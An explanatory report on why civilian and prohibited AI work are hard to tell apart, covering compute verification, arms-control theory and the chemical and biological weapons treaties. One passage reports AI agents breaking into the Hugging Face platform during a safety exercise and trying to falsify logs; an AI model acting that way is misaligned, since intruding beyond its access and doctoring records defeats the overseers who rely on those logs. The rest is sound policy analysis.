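# Dual-use ambiguity in AI: telling civilian from prohibited work

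## What dual use means and where it arises in AI

A technology is dual-use when it serves both permitted ends, such as commerce or science, and military or prohibited ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs, and the vats that grow vaccine cultures can grow pathogens. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use, across an unusually wide range of applications. *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, lists agricultural drones, care robots and chatbots as civilian applications, and autonomous weapons and image recognition that informs military decisions as military ones. In bidt's view, a strict ban on an entire dual-use technology is generally neither possible nor desirable, which leaves governments to define the limits of legitimate use.

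Each party to an agreement must then be able to check whether the others are staying within those limits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Much of the experience with verification comes from three treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and has its own inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but has no inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, but may use civilian nuclear power under inspection.

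A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set to change what it does. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Compute is the amount of calculation that training, fine-tuning or inference takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

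### Chips, buildings, models and people

AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and their design doesn't limit them to one subject. NVIDIA's H200 can train a shopping assistant or a system for reading spy-satellite images. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes it as the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get through approved export licences. An outside observer can follow shipments and count chips, which Scher and Thiergart expect to work better than hunting for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow. They also describe chips that could confirm their rough location by how fast they respond to servers around the world, although this would need better protection against tampering. Neither method would show what the chips are being used for.

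An observer with physical access to the hardware can learn somewhat more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The method works because in training the model makes a prediction, the software traces the error back through the network, and then it updates the weights, whereas inference stops after the prediction. The weight update makes training recognisable because power draw briefly drops, probably because memory speed limits that step. This is good evidence, though from only one chip, that an outsider can recognise training. But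 the classifier distinguishes only those three classes, and every AI model in the experiment was a language model, so the result cannot show whether a chatbot and a protein model look different. The explanation also doesn't depend on what the training data is about.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to their unusually high energy density and to the electrical substations or power plants that often stand beside them. Data centres that cool by evaporation use on average 1,800 to 2,900 litres of water per megawatt each hour, so a 100-megawatt site would use at least 180,000 litres an hour. An operator can avoid this water use by installing chillers, which need more electricity, and can lower the energy density by spreading the chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart likewise point out that several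 clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out one large training run together.

A meter on the building's supply cable would also show the rhythm of the work. In large training runs, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for that cycle. In simulated power traces where the operator made no attempt to hide, it caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and only two meter readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects a periodic schedule. A non-AI program that loops at a similar pace would also trigger it, as would regular bursts of requests to a finished model.

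Ownership alone does not show whether a building is used for civilian or military work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that states will put nominally civilian compute to military use. It says that intelligence agencies may well find all the relevant military sites, but that some high-risk military uses of AI may not involve an easily detected facility.

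An AI model is a set of files, so there is no building to photograph. If the developer publishes the weights or sells access, outsiders can query the model and learn what it can do. If the developer keeps it in-house, they see almost nothing. Even a complete list of the model's abilities would not show its purpose. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) recounts how a model that scientists use to discover new drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. An inspector who had found that model on a laboratory's server would have seen an ordinary pharmaceutical tool. The article also stresses that building such a weapon remains difficult and that existing chemical-weapons controls would get in the way.

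Research staff and their methods may be the hardest case to classify. Satellite navigation began as a military technology and later became a consumer product. In AI, according to an article in The Ploughshares Monitor, most of the interesting advances now happen in companies, and defence research agencies look for ways to adapt them. Ukraine, for example, uses computer vision, which extracts information from images, to scan drone footage for Russian troop movements. An observer can read published papers and job advertisements, and can notice when a laboratory's engineers move to a defence ministry, but cannot tell from a paper about spotting small objects in video who will use the method. The researchers may not know either, since civilian developers, according to the same article, do not design with military uses in mind. Even an honest interview with them would therefore reveal no military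 purpose.

### One data centre, four models

An invented example illustrates these observations together. A company runs a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the whole site does 8 × 10¹⁸. Over a year, the company trains four models, one after another. The sizes below are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

Training the commercial chatbot takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 145 days on all the site's chips. The protein model, which helps chemists design enzymes, takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 35 hours on all the chips. The targeting model, which finds vehicles and soldiers in drone video, takes only 10²² FLOP, and the company trains it on 200 chips in about 35 hours. To make the cyber-attack model, which breaks into other people's computers, the engineers fine-tune the chatbot's weights with another 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 35 hours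 on all the chips.

| Model in training | Power draw | Chip count | Staffing | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | Strong cycle, about once a second, for 145 days | 20,000 installed, all busy | Site technicians; language-model engineers working remotely | Heavy between chips; a large volume of text coming in |
| Protein model | The same kind of cycle for 35 hours | 20,000 installed, all busy | The same technicians; some biologists on the payroll | Heavy between chips; small files coming in |
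| Targeting model | A faint cycle under whatever else is running | 20,000 installed, 200 busy | The same technicians; computer-vision engineers | Light between chips overall; bulky video coming in |
| Cyber-attack model | A cycle for 35 hours, perhaps slower and with deeper dips | 20,000 installed, all busy | The same technicians; computer-security specialists | Heavy between chips; small files of code coming in |

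The differences between the rows track size and file format. The harmless job is by far the most conspicuous. The targeting model, the only one with an obviously military use, might not register on the meter, because in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues the detector learns to ignore small training runs, each with just over 1% of the peak power, as background. The cyber-attack model could show up as fine-tuning, which in the same simulation has a slower cycle than training from scratch (0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second, against 0.5 to 1.5) and a deeper swing in power. However, the two ranges overlap, and fine-tuning a customer-service assistant would look the same. The pace of a run depends on factors such as model size, batch size and the wiring between chips, so an observer might be confident that two jobs were different without knowing what either was.

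Staffing and incoming traffic are more direct evidence of what the work is, but each can have an innocent explanation. A company that defends banks against hackers hires the same kinds of security specialists as one that attacks them, and large volumes of incoming video could be for self-driving cars. If the operator encrypts its traffic, as most do, an outsider can see only volumes and addresses.

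The training data, the code, or the finished model's behaviour would distinguish the four, but none of these is visible from outside. Scher and Thiergart discuss how inspectors could get temporary access to code, re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, or interview employees and protect whistleblowers. They rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective and call the trusted data centre "a tall order". Such access can also expose trade and military secrets unrelated to a violation.

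### Military, dangerous, prohibited

Whether an AI activity is military, whether it is dangerous, and whether an agreement prohibits it are separate questions, though arguments about dual-use AI often treat them as one. A model that schedules an army's lorry repairs is military but poses little danger. A civilian activity can also be dangerous. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. The agents were reportedly built on models from OpenAI, a commercial developer. No armed force ran the exercise, and no treaty forbade it.

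Prohibition can differ from both of the others. Scher and Thiergart examine a rule under which no training run may exceed an agreed amount of compute, which they treat as a rough proxy for risk. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, only the chatbot in the invented data centre would break the rule. The cyber-attack model would also break it if the rule counted the compute behind the model's starting weights. Such a rule is far easier to check than a ban on targeting models, because compute can be estimated from chip counts and running times. However, in this example it would prohibit a harmless product and allow a weapon component.

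*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) holds that civilian and military AI research are completely inseparable, and that restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". This is nearly right for the four jobs above when they are observed only from outside the building. It goes too far as a claim about agreements in general, since a limit on compute applies whether or not the work is military. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is pessimistic about arms control for AI as a whole, arguing that military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and that states will integrate AI widely. It makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, whose development it expects to be distinguishable from most civilian AI work. That development may be distinguishable from work on a protein model or a small vision system. It would be harder to tell apart from training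 the largest commercial chatbots, because a superintelligence project would presumably also appear from outside as a very long run on a great many chips.

### What governments have agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to ban any class of AI development. The talks go back to President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, after which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (SCMP, 2026). The two sides had held a first session by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

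The fullest official account is a White House fact sheet from the summit that followed, which Berkowitz (2026) summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. It also describes a communication channel for incidents, though Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other.

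In November, US officials described cooperation with China on AI but gave few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further information on what these would be or when negotiations would start. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent also described an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's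 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The incident channel therefore addresses danger and the understanding addresses military use, but neither covers prohibited development.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a wider "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in November 2027. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of Politico's reporting, adds that he would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form the pact would take.

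## Why states struggle to limit technology they cannot tell apart

Governments have agreed limits on warships, long-range rockets and nuclear technology, although all three have civilian counterparts. They have failed to do the same for modern drones and cyber weapons. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why agreements fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difference to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how much an inspection would reveal.

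### Detection and disclosure

Arms-control agreements need monitoring, but a state that admits inspectors to prove its honesty may also reveal secrets, such as where its defences are weak. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this trade-off a primary reason arms control fails. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether a state was complying. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, the technology itself affects how close an inspection can come to that ideal.

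How easily inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology determines how much they need to see. This depends on four attributes. The first is physical properties. A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and materials, whereas some lethal biological agents that also have peaceful uses are microscopic. The second is the development pathway. If the same equipment and techniques produce both a weapon and a civilian product, a state can work towards the weapon while appearing to make the product. The third is the deployment pattern. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood at above-ground launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges. The fourth is how quickly civilian technology can be converted to military use, since a slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

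When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them and assign a single rating of high or low. If the rating is low, other states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Whether any state will accept such inspections depends on integration.

Integration has two attributes: pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of a technology's uses, and marginal cost, which is the cost of building and deploying one more unit. Cheap technology spreads into more places, so inspecting it exposes more. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They might learn the design of a valuable commercial power system. They might also find weak points that the factory's drones share with military drones the treaty doesn't cover, or work out how many drones the country could build in a war and which buildings to bomb first.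 Inspecting a nuclear power programme carries less of this risk because it reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

The two properties combine to give four cells. The table lists Vaynman and Volpe's name for each cell, what they expect there, and the historical episodes they place in it.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Niche technology | Permissive zone: best prospects. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970; early space technology | Detection constraint: modest prospects, with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology, and long-range rockets before 1970 |
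| Widely used technology | Disclosure constraint: modest prospects, with few or restricted inspections. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Dead zone: worst prospects. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

### The historical record

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and found 24. They checked the list against the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. Five technologies, such as rockets, appear twice because they changed over time, which makes 29 episodes.

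Both episodes in the permissive zone produced agreements. Among the sixteen widely used but recognisable technologies, states often agreed to some limits, and in eight episodes they did so without any cooperative monitoring. For example, the Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without using inspectors. Intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its heavy guns and armour. When states did use inspectors for these technologies, they restricted their access. The Korean armistice, for instance, limited inspectors to designated ports of entry.

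States have a mixed record of limiting niche technologies that are hard to distinguish. They reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but talks on rockets in the 1960s failed. Vaynman and Volpe treat the other two episodes, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, as neutral because states had other reasons to avoid limits. In the dead zone, the only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

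The pattern fits the theory, but only five episodes support the claim about the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support too, because of its verification problems, so it is unclear what kind of weak agreement would have counted against their theory. They also did their own ratings of the technologies, although they published the criteria.

A rival explanation is that states refuse to give up weapons that work. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, ranks military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Drones and cyber weapons are useful, and governments may have kept them for that reason alone. Vaynman and Volpe answer that military value cannot easily explain failures where both sides stood to gain from a limit. Their best evidence comes from two technologies that moved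 from one cell of their typology to another during the Cold War.

### Rockets become recognisable

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American reconnaissance satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites. But as a 1962 US intelligence estimate noted, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. The Americans therefore asked for extensive inspections of both missile and space-launch sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

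By the early 1970s, space launchers and intercontinental missiles had diverged. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, still used liquid fuel, and flew from well-known sites with extensive supporting equipment. The military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could tell the two apart with little difficulty. During the SALT talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and reached agreements with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

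Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites don't explain this change, because the 1971 estimate attributes it to the rockets and launch sites and includes little about improved cameras. Their argument is persuasive, since the Americans could already see the sites in 1964 but couldn't tell what they were for. However, the two countries also reached rough nuclear parity in these years, which made a deal more attractive. From the rocket case alone, we cannot separate the effect of parity from the effect of being able to tell the rockets apart.

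### Anti-satellite talks fail three times

Military and scientific satellites were easier to tell apart in the 1960s than they later became, because satellites then did only a few jobs and the two kinds looked different. A 1966 American report concluded that the Soviets would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned such weapons without providing for inspections of satellites.

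During the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned towards space stations, so spacecraft approached each other more often. The Space Shuttle, which the United States was still preparing, would be able to make such approaches too. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites also became more widely used, as armed forces came to rely on them for navigation, surveillance and precision strikes, and companies sold satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors.

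The Carter administration set out in 1978 to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the forthcoming Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded it as civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that. The Americans also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. The talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

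The Soviets made new proposals in the early 1980s, and Secretary of State George Shultz rejected them over verification concerns. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It argued that inspections might help in principle but would reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems. A third round of talks between 1987 and 1989 ended the same way, with US officials stressing the need for on-site inspection but refusing to accept the security risks.

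A government that wants to keep a weapon has a motive to blame verification, so these official statements are weak evidence. The timing of missile agreements is stronger evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, on ballistic missiles, in June 1979, while their first anti-satellite talks were making no progress. During the third round of anti-satellite talks, they agreed to elaborate missile inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Poor relations between the two countries cannot explain why missile talks succeeded and satellite talks failed in the same years.

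### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any signs of their purpose hidden in the source code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings to tell them apart. But because AI will be spread through the armed forces and the economy, states will fear that even limited access could expose other weapons or products. *The Manhattan Trap* bases its pessimism about AI arms control on the same framework.

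This conclusion goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, which exclude components (such as microprocessors), technologies that improve other weapons (such as propulsion), support functions (such as communications) and means of production. AI can fall into these categories, since a targeting model is a component of a weapon and a data centre is closer to a factory than to a missile. Vaynman and Volpe say that including such technologies would have appeared to strengthen their result, because no international agreement limits them. They left them out partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. The same caution applies to AI, because there are almost no historical cases in which states badly wanted to limit an enabling technology.

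Nuclear technology, which Vaynman and Volpe define as the capacity to produce material for bombs, may be the closest test of whether states can limit a technology whose civilian and military uses look alike. Outsiders can find an enrichment plant, like a data centre, but cannot tell which purpose it serves. An American official made this point in 1967 while arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states accepted those inspections because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else there. A large data centre may hold the work of hundreds of customers, so if the comparison is sound, the main problem for AI is how much else inspections would disclose.

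*The Tragedy of Productivity* rates nuclear technology as partly separable, because power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe rate it as indistinguishable. The ratings are compatible because the first concerns the material and the second concerns the plant. An inspector can tell civilian from weapons material by testing a sample, but not by looking at a satellite photograph of the plant. A similar test for AI would need something inside the data centre, such as the training data or the code, that separates permitted from prohibited work and that inspectors could examine without seeing everything else.

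Treating AI as one technology may also hide differences that an agreement could use. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates how easily military uses of foundation models can be told apart from civilian ones at each stage. Algorithms score very low, data low, and compute low to medium. The software system built around a model scores medium, and the military hardware that carries it scores high. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but they suggest that states would do better to limit weapons than models.

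### Banning particular applications

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable, but that states could ban some applications if the rule were clear and they could check each other's compliance. They point out that governments never tried to ban industrial technology as a whole, but tried to limit particular products of it, such as poison gas and submarines, with varying success.

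The most direct way to check a ban on an AI capability is to inspect the software. Lamberth and Scharre consider this weak, because a state could update the software as soon as the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring would catch the change, but it might also raise a false alarm if a routine update came just before a conflict. They propose regulating things that are harder to alter. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. It could also set rules for how uncrewed warships behave near other vessels, or restrict the chips that a prohibited capability needs.

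Limiting something observable avoids the question of what the software is for, but military versions must be easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Small drones are a poor candidate. Vaynman and Volpe place drones since 2006 in the dead zone because military and civilian models often look the same and both have many uses. Warships are more promising, since states have limited them before. But Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that rules for uncrewed ships would not cover AI that rivals cannot see, such as AI used in the command of nuclear weapons.

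### Borrowing from the missile treaty

The INF Treaty shows how inspectors can tell lookalikes apart with one well-chosen measurement. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets had to eliminate the SS-20 but could keep the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25's launch canister might conceal an SS-20.

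The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors could tell an SS-25 missile from an SS-20 without opening the canister. The SS-25 had one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 had three, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. After considerable discussion, the Soviets agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons from outside the canister. The American team compared its readings with benchmarks from a special inspection in the summer of 1989.

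*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no comparable test. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings in terms people can understand, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests starting by monitoring compute, with a system limited to military AI development. The original difficulty would remain, because someone would first have to establish which development was military. This problem did not arise with the neutron detector, because both missiles were weapons and the treaty had already named the banned one.

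Hickey, who works at OpenAI, proposes to borrow four other features of the treaty:

- States would agree red lines, such as a ban on models that can replicate themselves.
- They would share test results and eventually test each other's models, under what Hickey calls a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies".
- They would use AI to search satellite images and sensor data for violations.
- They would limit the weapons that AI models can control.

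Hickey considers searching satellite and sensor data the most promising way to improve distinguishability, but says there is too little research on it. The limits on weapons most resemble the original treaty, because inspectors can count launchers. Hickey concedes that inspectors would still struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running. The treaty also depended on a shared view that these missiles were destabilising, and Hickey found no such consensus between the United States and China about foundation models in 2024.

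The INF Treaty's inspections ended after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces. Ending them was tolerable because rebuilding a class of missiles takes time and intelligence agencies might notice. A state can replace an AI model much faster, so AI inspections would probably have to last as long as the agreement.

### Checking without seeing

If disclosure is the main obstacle, inspectors need a way to check AI work without learning its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out how this might work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The operator would declare which models it had trained and how. Secure computers would then re-run parts of the declared work, as in the trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart discuss. Power meters or other sensors would help estimate the site's total computing,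 and a gap between that estimate and the declaration would point to hidden work. The secure computers could also run agreed tests on a model. The weights, data and code would stay confidential throughout.

This is one of six approaches in the paper. The others are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so a failure in one would not necessarily make the whole system fail.

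The proposal matters for Vaynman and Volpe's theory because their dead zone depends on closer inspection meaning greater exposure. If confidential checks worked, large-scale AI would move towards the nuclear cell, where inspections are intrusive but tolerable. The checks are still at the research stage, and the working paper, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, has not been formally peer reviewed. It concedes that states could probably get around the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful instead because they think physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for the missing technology, but those inspections would bring back the exposure that states fear.

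Confidential checks would also miss small projects, such as the hypothetical targeting model with its 200 chips. They would show what data and code a project had used, but not its purpose. If the checks showed that a model was trained on drone video, the parties would still need a rule about whether that was allowed. The paper treats the choice of effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

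### Acting after the harm

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. An agreement might forbid certain cyber-attacks, for instance, without forbidding the models that could carry them out. Other states could then watch for the effects of an attack rather than inspect every data centre.

Under behavioural rules, states can respond only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable. That seems reasonable for a brief intrusion into a computer network, which the victim can repair and answer with sanctions, but it is much less reasonable for an engineered pandemic. The victim must also work out who was responsible, which Hickey notes is often difficult with cyber operations.

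### Rivalry without an agreement

Even when states are not negotiating limits, a state that cannot tell whether a rival's technology is for civilian use may prepare for the worst, and the rival may then do the same. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that this helps drive the competition between the United States and China. Kot attributes the ambiguity to a country's political economy as well as to the technology. The more control a government has over private companies, and the more closely its civilian and military industries are connected, the harder it is for foreigners to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

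Kot traces the effect through American export policy. From the 1990s the United States approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. As Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the military closer together, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to the whole country. The purpose of these controls was also ambiguous, since US officials said they were aimed at China's military but some observers saw an attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economy.

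The sequence is plausible, but Kot cautions that it comes from a single case. Growing fear of China could also have produced both the export controls and the belief that Chinese companies serve the army. If Kot is right, governments have some influence over how easily others can tell their civilian AI from their military AI, just as the superpowers made their missiles easier to recognise by moving them into silos. A government could make its civilian projects easier to trust by keeping its military AI work in separate companies and data centres, but its armed forces would then benefit less from commercial research.

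## Banning by purpose, from chemical weapons to AI

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover materials that also have ordinary uses in industry and medicine, so their drafters made purpose part of the definition of a banned item. This rule, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, bans an item unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. An AI agreement that borrowed the rule would not have to describe a physical difference between civilian and prohibited models, but its parties would need some other way to judge purpose.

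### How the treaties word the rule

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and publishes its text. Article II sets a default ban by defining toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that takes part in making a toxic one. Chlorine and many anaesthetics are toxic chemicals under this definition, so they count as weapons unless the exception applies.

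The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The exception for permitted purposes applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is therefore lawful if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Otherwise, it is a chemical weapon.

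The older BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, which National Academies Press reprints, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, preventive or other peaceful purposes. This part of the article requires that a justification exist and does not mention intention, so a government cannot satisfy it merely by declaring good intentions. The BWC has no exception for law enforcement.

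### Chlorine and unlisted poisons

Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, and the German army released it against Allied trenches near Ypres in 1915. The CWC allows a waterworks to keep a cylinder of chlorine, but it defines an identical cylinder as a chemical weapon if an air force keeps it to drop on a town, even before anyone drops it. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian government helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria denied responsibility.

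The CWC covers any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes, whether or not the treaty lists it, according to an OPCW information sheet. It therefore covers chlorine intended for weapons, even though chlorine is not in the treaty's schedules, which list chemicals for declaration and inspection. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, describes this rule too narrowly, as a ban on using toxic chemicals for the "exclusive purpose" of harming people. Article II does not require exclusivity, and it applies to possession as well as use.

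The same breadth lets the rule cover poisons not yet invented. Article II includes all toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". If an AI system proposed a new nerve agent and a robot made it for an army, the agent would be a chemical weapon as soon as it was made.

Something similar has already happened without AI. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. It still counted as a chemical weapon because they used it to poison people. Member states added four entries for nerve agents to the strictest schedule in 2020, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert group's report. A ban limited to scheduled chemicals would have had a gap of at least two years.

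### Why quantity matters

If the criterion depended only on intention, a government could defeat it by lying. The test of types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. Suppose a military base for 1,000 people keeps chlorine to treat its drinking water. At 200 litres per person a day and 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, it needs about 146 kilograms a year. If inspectors found 50 tonnes, more than 300 years' supply, they could ask the base to explain the excess even without knowing the commander's intentions.

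The type of chemical can also count against a stated purpose. Sarin is not used to treat drinking water, so running a waterworks would not explain having even a small amount of it.

But a plausible quantity does not prove a lawful purpose. On the same assumptions, a city of one million people needs 146 tonnes of chlorine a year, and an official could divert a tonne without making the total look odd. The test works for a stock that is out of proportion to its stated use, but it is much weaker when the lawful use is large.

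The definition of a chemical weapons production facility extends the same idea. It covers equipment for the final stage of making an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Outsiders can investigate whether a chemical has such a use without knowing the factory owner's intentions, because they can study how much of it industry and hospitals consume.

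Countries declare their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals to the OPCW, which can compare the declarations, but the records are poor. The OPCW group found that nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit declarations use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Heydenrych says that nobody can verify about 70% of the import and export data. For an unlisted chemical such as chlorine, inspectors would have to rely on other records, such as a waterworks' invoices.

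### Disputes over coverage and purpose

Governments have disagreed about how far the two treaties reach. The BWC bans biological agents for hostile purposes and equipment designed to use them that way. Switzerland observed that hardly any equipment has only that use, and reserved the right to decide for itself what the ban covered. The United States objected. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the United States considers an item banned if its design shows either that it could have no other use or that its makers intended it to be capable of the banned use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria. A ban on AI software "designed for" a prohibited purpose would probably have the same problem.

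Purpose can also change after production. UNODA notes that a BWC member may divert its biological weapons to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them, which changes their legal status but not their composition. Conversely, a lawful stock becomes a weapon when its owner decides to attack someone with it. Both treaties cover this case because they forbid keeping weapons as well as making them, but inspectors may see no sign of the change until someone fills a shell or loads an aircraft.

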